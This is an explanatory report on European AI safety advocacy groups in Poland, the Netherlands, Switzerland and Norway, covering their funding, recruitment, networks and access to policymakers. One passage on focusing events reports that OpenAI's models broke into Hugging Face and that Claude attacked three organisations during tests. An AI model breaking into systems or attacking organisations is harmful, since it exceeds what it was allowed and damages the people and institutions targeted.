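# AI safety advocacy organisations in Europe: how small communities grow and try to reach policymakers

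## What these organisations are and why policymakers are hard to reach

AI safety advocacy organisations press governments and the public to guard against serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including the loss of human control over it. Most of the European ones are small non-profits. Some consist of a few unpaid volunteers with a website, and a handful pay staff in London or Brussels. AI safety is the wider effort to prevent such harm, including laboratory research. Advocacy is the political part of that effort, which involves asking policymakers or the public to support a particular policy or position.

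European groups that call themselves AI safety organisations mostly belong to the camp that fears losing control of AI. Many other people also campaign about AI. Researchers who study bias in AI systems, or the treatment of the workers who help to train them, often regard talk of human extinction as a distraction from harm that AI already does. *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models*, published by NDTV Profit, described camps with clashing priorities, though they had begun to join forces in 2026 over the speed of AI development.

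### Four kinds of organisation

Many groups start with field-building, which means recruiting, training and connecting people so that more of them work on AI safety. For example, AI Safety Bulgaria, a national community, began in 2024 with a few volunteers who ran courses for the whole country, and built up its meetings in Sofia only afterwards. A group like that may never speak to a minister. Its theory of change, meaning how it expects its activities to lead to the result it wants, is that some of its members will take jobs in research or government in a few years and have influence there.

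Policy institutes write proposals and take them to officials. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes a proposal from Pour Demain, a Swiss institute. Pour Demain judged the planned staff and budget of the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for the most capable AI models, to be inadequate, and proposed at least 160 people for that supervision by 2030. An official can put a number like that in a budget request if it arrives at the right moment.

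Campaigns approach many elected politicians. ControlAI, in London, gives briefings in which its staff explain an issue to a lawmaker or the lawmaker's assistants, then ask for the lawmaker's public support. One of its policy advisers met more than 70 members of the UK's legislatures between late 2024 and May 2025, as García Martínez recounts in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*.

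Protest groups use street demonstrations and the press. PauseAI's volunteers march and hand out leaflets calling for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems until someone can show that they are safe. They also lobby legislators, so the distinction between protest groups and campaigns is not always clear. Nor is the one between student groups and policy organisations, since a French student association, EffiSciences, gave rise to a national policy organisation.

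### Where they came from

Much of Europe's AI safety advocacy grew out of effective altruism, a movement that took shape around Oxford in about 2011 and whose followers try to do the most good they can with their money or time. Many of them came to prioritise catastrophic risks because the harm would be so large and so few people were working to prevent it. University groups spread the idea, and the movement already had the conferences, offices and small grants that a new field needs. Outside London and Berkeley, an effective altruism group was often the only local place to discuss AI risk. Some organisers now want more distance between AI safety and effective altruism, partly because it is awkward to invite outsiders to an AI safety event that is really an effective altruism conference.

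The audience for AI safety changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Bill Gates, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who laid the foundations of modern AI. European campaigners have relied on the statement ever since. García Martínez found that an unknown adviser who tells a politician that AI might cause human extinction has to prove it on the spot, but that showing the politician a list of famous signatories makes much of that proof unnecessary. Some politicians reply that technology executives exaggerate what their products can do to attract investment. She answers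 that Hinton quit Google to speak about the risks, and that employees have given up shares worth millions to do the same. This answers the charge of hype fairly well, but the statement contains no probability or policy, so a minister can agree with all of it without taking any action.

The field grew quickly in these years, but the figures are uncertain. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that it has about 1,100 full-time equivalents worldwide (one full-time equivalent is the work of one person employed full time). About 500 of those do non-technical work such as policy and advocacy, up from roughly 100 in the same author's 2022 count. Part of the rise comes from a longer list of organisations, and the author guessed the headcounts from team pages and LinkedIn. The blogger deathisbad (2026) mapped the field for MATS, a research training programme, in *AI Safety Ecosystem Research*.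 The same people appeared on several organisations' lists, and many websites were quick weekend projects. Neither source gives a figure for Europe.

### Who pays

Governments now put more money into AI safety than philanthropists do; *A genealogy of AI safety* dates the change to about 2023. Most of that money goes to research. In September 2026, for instance, Canada and Germany gave 300 million Canadian dollars to LawZero, Bengio's non-profit laboratory, which will open a Berlin office, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. Advocates depend far more on private donors. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which a grant-making platform keeps up to date, has the best public figures, though some are guesses. These are worldwide totals for the six funders with the largest expected budgets for 2026, and for a smaller one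 in Berlin:

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | American, formerly Open Philanthropy; the 2026 sum covers other catastrophic risks too |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | American; owns a large stake in OpenAI and takes no applications for AI safety work |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Mainly advises wealthy donors on where to give |
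| Astralis Foundation | no figure | about $100m | British and Swedish; AI governance in Europe and Asia is a main purpose |
| Macroscopic | $30m | up to $100m | Swiss; the 2026 sum also covers other causes, such as animal welfare |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian co-founder of Skype, is its main donor |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | about $10m | Berlin |

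The list of funders is less varied than it looks. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, is one of the two main donors behind Coefficient Giving, and he also supplied $29 million of the $63 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round. A small national group that fails to convince him or his advisers has few other funders to approach.

That may be changing a little. In September 2026, the German technology investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years, according to the onvista press release *Deutscher Tech-Investor Jan Beckers stellt 50 Millionen Euro bereit* (2026). His foundation had already backed Safe AI Germany and the KIRA Center. For comparison, the European AI & Society Fund reports in *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI* that it has granted €13.6 million since 2020, across 27 countries, to groups that work on AI's effects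 on people and society.

### Who decides

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws. The European Parliament and the Council, where ministers of the 27 member states sit, each examine and amend the proposal, and it becomes law only if both accept the same text. They adopt more than 85% of such laws at the first reading or early in the second, according to the Council of the European Union's *The ordinary legislative procedure*, so an outside group has to make its case early, while officials are still drafting. The EU adopted the AI Act through this procedure in 2024. Officials in Brussels also make decisions when they enforce the Act. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has had the power to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose AI models (those that can do many different tasks, such as the models behind chatbots), test the models and order a company to withdraw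 one. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

National governments influence EU law through the Council, where their ministers vote and their experts go through each proposal line by line in working parties. A well-informed civil servant from a small country can raise an objection there as easily as one from Germany. Governments also appoint the authorities that enforce the AI Act for most AI systems, though not for the underlying models. Much of this enforcement has yet to begin, because the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 where the AI is part of an already regulated product, according to *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under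 the microscope* (Help Net Security, 2026). Switzerland and Norway are outside the EU and have no vote in the Council, though Norway adopts much EU law through the European Economic Area.

Britain left the EU in 2020, so the AI Act binds British companies only when they do business in the EU. Ministers control most of Parliament's timetable and introduce nearly every bill that becomes law. They also have a technical adviser that few other governments can match, the AI Security Institute (AISI). It tests advanced models, often before release, but cannot forbid a company to release one. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, judges that political support for this work has weakened.

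A parliamentarian's support is far from a government decision. A British MP can sign a statement, question a minister or introduce a private member's bill (a bill from a member who is not a minister), but few of these bills pass. A member of the European Parliament can amend a proposed law but cannot introduce one. Parliament may ask the Commission for a proposal, which the Commission may refuse if it gives its reasons. These actions put pressure on the people who decide, who may still refuse to act.

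### Why they are hard to reach

The obvious obstacle is lack of time. García Martínez found that British MPs have three to five staff each, few of whom know much about AI. These staff spend most of their day on constituents' problems. AI also competes with every other issue for their attention, and politicians are more likely to take up an issue when they think voters care about it. Regulators are short of staff too. The AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor companies worldwide as enforcement began, according to *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, an Associated Press story carried by KIRO 7.

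The technology industry has far more people for this work. Its lobbyists in Brussels rose from 699 full-time equivalents in 2023 to 890 in 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *Big Tech lobby spending hits new record in Brussels, claims report*. That is more than the 500 or so people estimated to do non-technical AI safety work worldwide, though the comparison is rough because the lobbyists cover every kind of technology law. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two non-profits that campaign against corporate lobbying, found that technology companies declare €151 million a year in the EU's Transparency Register, as Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims*. LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) gives a lower total of €73 million, but it counts only the 23 technology companies and associations that declare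 €1 million or more.

The share of meetings with commissioners' private offices that went to non-governmental organisations of all kinds fell from 22% in Ursula von der Leyen's first term as Commission president to 16% in her second, according to Table.Media figures cited by LobbyControl. When the Commission held five workshops on simplifying its digital laws, 114 companies and nine civil society organisations attended.

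Governments of small countries without a leading AI developer, such as Poland and Norway, may still have some influence over AI, but there are strong reasons for doubt. In May 2026 even the European Commission had no access to Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability had alarmed governments. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that the Commission had held four or five meetings with the company, and that Britain's AISI was the only European authority that had tested the model. Britain has no major AI developer either, since DeepMind has belonged to Google since 2014, but AISI was skilled enough that companies were willing to give it access. A smaller country could try the same on a smaller scale. EU members also have a vote in the Council and a share in a market that AI companies do not want to lose. The Centre for Future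 Generations, in *AI preparedness*, proposes that Europe, as an outsider to the rivalry between the United States and China, provide the technology for checking that countries keep their agreements on AI, though this is only an idea so far.

### Output, outcome and counterfactual

Every group in this field can list what it has done. Working out what difference that made also requires knowing what changed and whether it would have changed anyway.

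Suppose a group in an invented country briefs forty members of parliament about AI in spring, and in autumn the government opens an office to test AI models. The meetings are an output, something the group produced. The office is an outcome, a change in what the government does. The counterfactual is what would have happened without the group. If the finance ministry had set money aside for the office the winter before, the office would almost certainly exist anyway, and the briefings explain next to nothing. If the minister first heard of the idea from one of the forty members, the group has a decent claim to have influenced the decision. In either case, the group will probably mention the meetings and the office side by side in its annual report.

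The influence of advocacy groups is hard to separate from the effects of other events. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and Anthropic then reported that Claude had attacked three organisations during tests. Political scientists call a sudden incident that pushes an issue up the agenda a focusing event. In October the European Commission asked both companies for details, and by December it was considering formal investigations, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, which cites Bloomberg. Groups that had spent years asking Brussels to be tougher got some of what they wanted, but the Commission might well have done the same without them.

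Claims about industry's influence deserve the same scepticism. LobbyControl treats the delay and loosening of the AI Act as a victory for company lobbyists. Companies did ask for these changes, but Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, had already named the Act as a target for deregulation in his September 2024 report on Europe's economy, and the Commission had its own reasons to listen to him. The third question seldom has a firm answer. Useful evidence includes dates, a group's own wording reappearing in a law, and the word of an official who has nothing to gain by giving the group credit.

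## Poland and the Netherlands: volunteer communities and the network between them

Volunteers do most of the work in the Polish and Dutch AI safety communities, and they spend far more time recruiting than lobbying. An organisation that hopes to persuade a ministry first needs members who understand advanced AI, and such people are sparse in Europe outside London. The European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS) has tried to turn volunteer groups like these into organisations led by a paid director, with mixed results.

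### AI Safety Poland

In about 2024 Piotr Zaborszczyk, a Polish programmer, asked donors for money to recruit students at the University of Warsaw. He told them that Poland had no AI safety organisations, which he thought was a waste of talent. On his Manifund grant page, *Reach the university that trained close to 20% of OpenAI early employees*, he pointed out that 10 of 50 early OpenAI employees were Polish, and that most of the ten came from that university.

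AI Safety Poland filled the gap soon afterwards. Marcel Windys and Jakub Nowak, two members of the Polish effective altruism community, set up a Slack workspace for it. Chris Szulc, the director of Effective Altruism Poland, backed them, and the group is still formally a project of his organisation. It began to grow when two researchers joined. Jakub Kryś worked in London for SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk. Patryk Wielopolski had a doctorate in AI and good contacts in Polish universities, and was taking a career break.

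Szulc (2025) writes in *State of EA Poland in 2025, Goals for 2026, and Funding Opportunity* that most of the year's progress came in October or later. Forty-three people attended the first online talk on 23 October, an introduction by Kryś that AI Safety Poland (2025) advertised as the start of a fortnightly series. Four talks that autumn had an average of 25 listeners, and about 40 people came to a social event after a machine learning conference.

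In early 2026 the group held meetups around the country. AI Safety Poland (2026) counted at least 35 people in Warsaw, about 50 in Poznań, 85 in Kraków and 160 in Wrocław. In Warsaw, 90 or more had shown interest, but the room was too small for them all. These are the organisers' own figures, and the sign-up pages show higher numbers. The event page for Poznań lists 69 people as having attended, which is a reason to be careful with the group's total of 959 sign-ups for 29 events. That total also counts some people many times.

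In Warsaw, Poznań and Wrocław the group had a local host with its own audience, which probably explains much of the turnout. Zaborszczyk tried to recruit largely by himself and did much worse. After 15 hours at AI gatherings in Warsaw he had found nobody who wanted to join a group about extinction risk, so in late June 2025 he moved his recruiting online. He spent more than 200 hours sending cold messages to over 20,000 people in Facebook groups. About 160 of them, under 1%, joined his chat group, and most of those only read other people's messages. That October, thirty people came to a panel discussion he helped to organise at the university, and one of them became an active member of his online community. He moved the community to a new platform in December and had about 80 members there when he reported to his donors.

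He also guessed in his report that without the grant he would have done less than half as much. Most organisers leave out this kind of estimate.

#### Finding, convincing and placing people

AI Safety Poland's theory of change is to find talented people, convince them that the risk from AI is high and neglected, and help them learn enough to work on it. The organisers say this is what one would expect from a "European country that's not a globally important player". They leave most of the training to international programmes because they lack the capacity to run their own.

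Zaborszczyk, who has brought about 50 people into the group's Slack, thinks it does too little to convince people, prefers subjects such as explainable AI, and is too timid to talk about extinction. The complaint is partly fair. Speakers at the meetups covered deepfakes, AI models in mathematics, and the effect of chatbots on users' mental health, all topics that an academic host can comfortably advertise. But the AI Safety Poland website opens with an argument that ends in human extinction, and one of the online talks in early 2026 dealt with the economics of advanced AI and the probability of catastrophe. The organisers seem to have chosen topics with broad appeal, and some of the people they attract will never hear the argument that brought the founders together.

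The main programme is career advice, which the organisers consider the most effective thing they do. Advisers meet people one at a time to discuss what they already know, what they lack, and which courses or jobs might suit them. On its *Career Mentoring* page, AI Safety Poland invites students, people early in their careers, researchers, and anyone else with a serious interest. Kryś held 15 of these sessions in 2025, though the group only promoted them properly from October. (Szulc's summary at the top of the same post gives the number of people advised as eight, which may be an older count.) For the spring of 2026, the group planned to have at least two advisers, run a workshop on changing careers, and apply to Coefficient Giving for funding, with career advice at the centre of the application.

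The organisers are less pleased with their Slack, where they judged activity to be low and dependent on newcomers and a few enthusiasts. Monthly active users rose from 85 in January 2026 to 120 by the end of March, and 60 of those 120 posted something.

#### Money and the half-time director

All this costs very little. BlueDot Impact, which runs online AI safety courses, gave the group $4,800, approving it in less than two hours. The money was meant to cover most of the local costs of five events, a little under $1,000 each. The organisers or their partners paid for the rest.

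Labour would be the larger cost, but volunteers supply it free. Nowak became executive director in the spring of 2026, working half time and apparently without pay. He committed to six months, until the end of September, and would continue full time if the role suited him and the group found the money. Szulc puts the cost of an employee at about $3,000 a month, of which the employee receives a little over half after tax and social security. At that rate, Nowak's six months of half-time work were worth about $9,000, nearly twice the grant.

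No public account of how the trial ended had been found by early December 2026, so it is unclear whether Nowak went full time, carried on as before or stepped back. The group was still active in late May, when it scheduled a talk on AI Safety Poland's *Mathematical discovery in the age of AI* (2026). The organisers had planned a summer break from the talks, so a quiet summer would be weak evidence that the group had stopped. Its activity in the autumn would be better evidence, because the organisers had hoped to hold a Warsaw AI Safety Day in the second half of the year, modelled on one in Zürich, if they could raise the money.

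### One recruit's route

Wielopolski is the best documented example of someone who passed through the whole programme. He was already reading about AI safety on his own when he came across the group's website. He booked a session with Kryś, who helped him see what he knew and what he was missing, and told him about ML4Good, an intensive course that French organisers started. He took the course, and meanwhile he had joined AI Safety Poland as an organiser. By the spring of 2026 he was a research manager at MATS, a research training programme.

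| Stage | What Wielopolski did | Polish numbers |
|---|---|---|
| First contact | Read alone, then found the website | About 330 people at the four main meetups of early 2026 |
| Community | Became an organiser | 120 active on Slack in a month, 60 of them writing |
| Career advice | One session with Kryś | 15 sessions in 2025 |
| Training, usually abroad | ML4Good | No published count |
| Job | MATS | One published case |

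The table makes the route look more orderly than it is. Wielopolski had gone through it before the meetups took place, and he did not need one to become interested. The rows also describe different groups of people, so dividing one by the next does not give a success rate.

Szulc hopes that about 10% of Effective Altruism Poland's general career sessions will lead to something substantial, such as a job, a grant or an internship in a priority field, and about 20% to a smaller step such as a course. He warns that these figures come from a small sample. If the AI safety sessions did equally well, the 15 held in 2025 would lead to something substantial for one or two people. Results can also take a long time. Another Pole he describes took about two and a half years to get from a first exchange on Facebook to a job at an effective altruism organisation.

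Szulc says that even the single success, Wielopolski's move into the field, is not attributable to AI Safety Poland. Wielopolski had a doctorate in AI and was already studying AI safety in his spare time, so he had a good chance of finding MATS by himself. The session with Kryś may have saved him some months. A similar session might matter far more to a student in Poznań who knows nobody in the field, but the group has not yet published such a case.

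### Recruits who leave

AI Safety Poland sends people to foreign programmes for training, and most of the employers are also abroad, so the people it helps succeed often leave Poland. Kryś was a MATS fellow and works in London. Tomek Korbak, who gave one of the group's early talks, was at Anthropic when Zaborszczyk drew up his list of possible advisers. Some Poles left to join OpenAI in its first years, before the Polish AI safety community existed, but the community may be speeding up the drain. AI Safety Poland does not publish how many people leave.

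Whether the departures are a loss depends on the group's aims. The final goal in its theory of change is to reduce the risk from AI, and a researcher can contribute to that as well in London as in Warsaw, and perhaps better with colleagues nearby. But on its website, the group also promises more people doing technical safety work in Poland, and Polish decision-makers who treat AI risk as a serious problem. Those aims require people who stay, or at least come back. A Polish ministry that needs someone to attend a meeting at short notice is unlikely to call a person who has moved abroad.

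Emigrants continue to help. Kryś gives his career advice from London, and many of the online speakers work abroad. Wielopolski was still giving the introductory talk in Kraków and Wrocław in March 2026. This kind of help is more useful for recruitment, which works well enough over a video call, than for politics.

The organisers have some ideas for keeping people in Poland. Szulc thinks that because the AI safety job market is so crowded, the advisers should perhaps focus on helping talented people raise their own grants. A researcher with a personal grant can live anywhere, and Polish living costs make the money last. Filip Sondej, an independent researcher with a grant from what is now Coefficient Giving, has already done this and has agreed to mentor others. The group also wants to help doctoral students at Polish technical universities set up elective courses on AI safety, which would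 bring at least some of the teaching, and the teachers' salaries, to Poland.

### The Dutch coordination forum

The Netherlands, by contrast, started with many local groups and no national network to connect them. By November 2023 students and researchers had set up AI safety groups in Amsterdam, Delft, Eindhoven, Groningen, Tilburg and Utrecht. The country also had the campaign group Existential Risk Observatory and PauseAI, whose volunteers had organised several protests. These groups were only sporadically in contact. *Dutch AI Safety Coordination Forum* (HenningB and Herbert, 2023) describes an attempt to improve this through regular meetings of one or two representatives from each group, to be tried for two quarters. Groups that worked on AI policy did not attend.

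The students' local groups in Amsterdam, Delft, Groningen, Tilburg and Utrecht had taken 162 people through the introductory AI safety course, 48 of them in Delft. Another 74 people had gone to hackathons, where teams attempt a small research project in a day or two, 55 of them in Delft. More than 1,500 had attended an online talk and question session with OpenAI researchers, hosted by several universities at once, though some may have come out of interest in OpenAI rather than AI safety.

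The representatives had nothing to offer people once the course was over. They complained of a gap in the career path at that point, too few senior academics willing to supervise projects, and a shortage of jobs in the Netherlands and elsewhere. The groups also had different theories of change and did not always pass opportunities on to one another. Some found that the media treated catastrophic risk as taboo.

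They voted for three targets:

- to try out three activities, such as a mentorship programme, for people who had finished the introductory course, by the end of June 2024
- to write a strategy for approaching established academics, by the end of March 2024
- to hold one national event for at least 200 people, by the end of June 2024

Small working groups were meant to deliver these targets. After the second meeting the organisers gave up on the groups because members had no time to contribute much. In November 2023, four months before the earliest deadline, HenningB and Herbert wrote that they expected the forum to continue as a place to share news and discuss problems, but not to work on the targets.

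There is no published evidence that the forum met any of the three targets. Individual groups may have done some of the work for their own reasons. For example, AI Safety Amsterdam has since advertised for researchers to supervise students, which is roughly what a strategy for academics would have recommended. But if a group met a target without the forum, that does little to justify having a national one.

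The forum failed because it gave its representatives a second unpaid job. Each of them already ran a local group in their spare time, usually alongside a degree. The forum had identified a shortage of organisers as one of its main problems, but then adopted a plan that needed more of them.

### ENAIS and its attempts to pay someone

Researchers and organisers from several countries founded ENAIS in the spring of 2023 because AI safety groups in Europe had little contact with one another. A temporary board of volunteers ran it at first. In its founding announcement, ENAIS offered a map and a directory of people in the field, and support for anyone starting a group. It also hoped to improve policy proposals such as the EU AI Act by helping policymakers and technical researchers find each other.

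Some of ENAIS's services need very little money. According to its post *There are now monthly coordination calls for European AIS field builders*, organisers could join a 25-minute video call on the last Tuesday of most months, which gave people from each country about enough time to say what they were doing. A newsletter accompanied the calls. The largest project is AI Safety Collab, an introductory course that local groups share. The groups advertise it and find discussion leaders, while ENAIS handles the applications, timetables and training. Lili and Dennis (2025), in *AI Safety Collab 2026 Winter*, report that 54% of participants in recent rounds finished and that satisfaction averaged 9.5 out of 10, though people who dropped out may not have filled in the form. Thousands have taken part over the years, but ENAIS could not pay the discussion leaders for the winter round.

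Gergő Gáspár, who directed ENAIS until 2025, concluded that there was a limit to what volunteers could do and that the next step was paid staff in cities and countries. In 2024 he proposed starting in Brussels. He argued that the city had several think tanks doing good work on AI safety, but no group with paid staff to bring the wider community together or reach people outside it.

He argued that the AI Office and the AI safety field were both short of senior professionals, that few organisations tried to recruit them, and that most courses were for students. The experts already in Brussels were too busy to teach newcomers, but a paid organiser could use their names and contacts to attract lawyers, officials and consultants, and introduce hundreds of them a year to AI safety. He left lobbying to the think tanks, which he thought better placed to ask for meetings at the European Parliament.

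One reply to his post complicated the claim of neglect by pointing to an existing programme. A former participant described the EU Tech Policy Fellowship, which took about 12 people from some 300 applicants, gave them eight weeks of intensive training in how to influence EU policy, and helped many of them into six-month placements. The number of rejected applicants suggests that the shortage was of places rather than interest. Gáspár's group would have taken people with less commitment and more experience.

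He also admitted that the idea could do harm, especially in Brussels, because so much AI policy is made there. He asked anyone who thought the group a bad idea to write to him, anonymously if they preferred. He did not say what the harm might be, but an inexperienced organiser who annoys officials in a city of that size could make work harder for every think tank that shares the cause.

ENAIS then looked for a director for the Brussels group. Its *Executive Director for AIS Brussels expression of interest* offered €80,000 to €120,000 before tax, of which the director would keep roughly half, and programmes were to begin early in 2025. ENAIS did not yet have the money and hoped either to raise it or to help a good candidate apply for it. By October 2025 the network was looking for a new director of its own, and gergo (2025), in *ENAIS is looking for an Executive Director (apply by 20th October)*,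 named two groups that it had helped to start, AI Safety Dublin and the Dutch Network for AI Safety. The Brussels group was not among them, and there is no public sign that it ever opened.

The terms of that advertisement show how few resources ENAIS had. It offered €25 to €40 an hour for 20 to 25 hours a week, initially for six months, or between €13,000 and €26,000 in total. The person hired was to direct a network across the whole continent and raise money for new projects.

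#### The Dutch Network for AI Safety

The Dutch plan got further. In the first half of 2025, Gáspár, Landes and colleagues published *AIS Netherlands is looking for a Founding Executive Director (EOI form)*, which sought someone to found a national organisation on a salary of €45,000 to €78,000. Again, nobody had yet agreed to pay the salary. The backers included Herbert, who had helped to launch the forum, and the director of the Existential Risk Observatory. The new organisation was to give career advice, run courses for experienced professionals, and place some of them in Dutch policy organisations. Its backers planned to judge it by the number of people who won research fellowships, founded projects or moved into AI safety jobs, and by the number of policy fellows. These targets were closer to results than the forum's, which had been for activities, but none was for a change in government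 policy.

The Dutch Network for AI Safety (DNAIS) appears to have come out of this. It launched at an evening event in Amsterdam, held with BlueDot Impact and Effective Altruism Netherlands. A guest spoke about the geopolitics of AI, and 37 people had signed up, according to BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Meet-up Amsterdam*. Dennis Howell, one of the network's founders, was also head of operations at ENAIS. It is not clear whether DNAIS has a paid director, and it has published no figures for the measures its backers proposed.

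#### A network built from below

ENAIS started with a European network and then looked for national groups to join it. *A Distributed Approach to European AI Safety Coordination*, a 2025 plan by a field-builder in Zürich, proposes starting with local groups instead, because people stay interested in a subject when they can talk about it in person and in their own language. Successful local groups would grow into national organisations, which can deal with ministries, universities and companies. Strong national organisations would then create the international body, at first perhaps as a project of one of them.

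The plan is attractive because it lets an organiser test demand before asking a donor for €80,000. If nobody comes to a group in one city, the organiser has lost only a few evenings. The plan is modelled on the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports effective altruism groups around the world, and the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat and gives each of its student groups about $1,000 a year in basic funding. Both had years longer to develop than the main AI safety organisations and can give money to new groups. The writer thinks ENAIS stayed small because it never had that kind of money and because the national organisations beneath it were too weak.

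That diagnosis fits the Dutch evidence only in part. The Netherlands had more of the local groups the plan asks for than almost anywhere else, yet they could not sustain three working groups. A national organisation formed only after outsiders, including ENAIS, pushed for one. A plan that relies on local volunteers to scale themselves up probably underestimates how tired they are. The writer meant to carry out the plan from Zürich during 2025, but no such network has appeared yet.

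### Are national groups worth having?

The usual argument for national groups is language, and it is stronger for officials, journalists and the wider public than for Polish researchers, who have no trouble following AI Safety Poland's online talks in English. The group says its Slack is the only place online to discuss AI safety in Polish, though Zaborszczyk's group now has a Discord for this too. National groups can also take up local subjects that nobody in London will. At the Kraków meetup, a developer of Bielik, a family of Polish language models, explained the safety filter the team had built for it, and in Warsaw a NASK researcher spoke about keeping models safe in languages other than English.

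A national organisation also helps with access, because it can be the single point of contact for a ministry or a university and knows which professors matter. Wielopolski's contacts helped AI Safety Poland more than any grant. Access depends partly on trust. Szulc notes that articles in the Polish press sometimes present effective altruism as a philosophy for Silicon Valley bros. AI Safety Poland wants to register as its own legal entity, partly because another movement's name on its documents may confuse outsiders. An international network with the same origins would have the same difficulty, without local friends to vouch for it.

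However, the groups are badly understaffed. One illness, new job or round of exams can stop a programme, as the Dutch working groups show. Effective Altruism Poland had two employees in 2025, and Szulc ran it alone for four months while the other was on sick leave. Staff shortages at such an organisation also put at risk any volunteer group that depends on it for its legal existence.

In the Netherlands, a student can meet AI safety through a university group, DNAIS, ENAIS, BlueDot Impact or Effective Altruism Netherlands, several of which advertise much the same introductory course. This overlap does little harm, because the materials are free and a second discussion group can meet on another evening. Duplication matters more when groups seek funding for salaries. In its *Executive Director for AIS France expression of interest*, ENAIS sought a founder for a French group, although France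 has CeSIA, a more established national organisation. Such proposals go to the same few donors, and a donor who pays for a second organisation in Paris may have no money left for a first one in Warsaw.

The harder objection is that these groups may have little effect. Suppose that AI Safety Poland prepares one more good candidate for a foreign fellowship with 12 places and 300 applicants. If she gets in, someone else does not, and the field gains only to the extent that she is better. Dutch organisers complained of a lack of jobs and Szulc of a crowded market, so the field seems to be short of places and supervisors, and an extra junior recruit adds little. Gáspár's answer would be to recruit people who are already senior. ENAIS says that it most wants experienced professionals to found city and national groups, because they attract others like themselves. That seems right, and groups run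 by students for students are weaker because they lack such founders.

Still, half a year of AI Safety Poland costs less than $15,000, including Nowak's time at Polish rates and the BlueDot grant. If that brings one capable person into the field a year earlier, most funders would call it a bargain. The case for a Brussels director at €80,000 or more is weaker, because it costs several times as much for the same uncertain effect, and a mistake there would do more damage.

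### Contact with governments

Neither national group is known to have briefed its own government.

The Dutch forum could hardly have done so, since it left out the policy groups and had no staff. DNAIS has announced nothing similar. The Dutch government's *International strategy for safe and responsible AI transition* (2026), which three ministers sent to parliament on 3 July, sets out how the country wants to work with other states on safe AI. There is no public evidence that DNAIS contributed to it. The Existential Risk Observatory and PauseAI, which belonged to the forum, campaign under their own names.

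Poland's Act on Artificial Intelligence Systems began to apply on 11 August 2026, though some chapters, including those on inspections and penalties, take effect later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Poland* (2026). AI Safety Poland had been running for more than a year by then. It lists Polish decision-makers among the people it wants to convince, but its published account of early 2026 and its plans for the rest of the year mention no meeting with a minister, a member of parliament or the officials responsible for the law. The organisers were considering events on AI governance with policy experts. Their closest contact with the state had been the Warsaw meetup, for which NASK lent them a room and supplied one of the speakers.

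## Switzerland and Norway: policy groups in small states

Pour Demain in Switzerland and Langsikt in Norway are think tanks whose paid staff write policy proposals and take them to ministries, which the Polish and Dutch volunteers rarely have time to do. Both countries are rich and have strong universities but no leading AI developer. Officials in Bern and Oslo are fairly easy to meet, but they have little power over the companies that build the most advanced models.

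### Pour Demain

In early 2026 Pour Demain had four or five people working on AI in Brussels and Switzerland, plus some consultants, according to *AI Safety Policy Programme Lead*, its advertisement for someone to manage them. The advertisement describes Pour Demain as young, with a start-up culture, but gives no founding date (it was publishing on AI by 2023). The advertisement also names no donors, so it is unclear whether Pour Demain depends on the same few funders as most of the field.

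The new manager would press for strong enforcement of the EU AI Act, which was the Brussels half of the job, and seek public money for research into safer kinds of AI. The manager would also work on the global AI summit that Switzerland expected to host in 2027. Pour Demain's advertisement begins by inviting applicants to "coordinate the Swiss AI Summit 2027", but the government coordinates the summit, and the advertisement later describes the task as leading Pour Demain's own work on it.

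David Marti, who leads the group's AI policy work, has a background in physics and used to work at the Swiss Federal Office for the Environment, according to Weblaw's *David Marti*. He also belongs to an expert group on AI risk at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. His OECD profile page, *David Marti*, oddly lists him as a business representative. A former civil servant is useful to a group like this because he knows how a ministry handles a paper before it reaches the minister.

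### A study of hospitals and power grids

In the same advertisement, Pour Demain takes some credit for "advancing AI safety in critical infrastructure". This seems to refer to its 2023 study *Navigating the AI Landscape in Switzerland*, for which Marti and three co-authors interviewed experts from 38 Swiss organisations about AI in energy and health. The experts hoped for better healthcare and a more resilient grid, but were unsure who would be liable when an automated decision went wrong. According to the study, both industries also lacked the kind of evaluation schemes and certificates they use for other technologies.

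It was a sensible subject to bring to the Swiss government, because an official who would not meet about human extinction might well meet about the electricity supply, and testing AI in a power station takes some of the same skills as testing more dangerous systems. Marti also made the wider argument in the press, in an article with Luca Schaufelberger under a title about Switzerland's need for a clearer view of AI.

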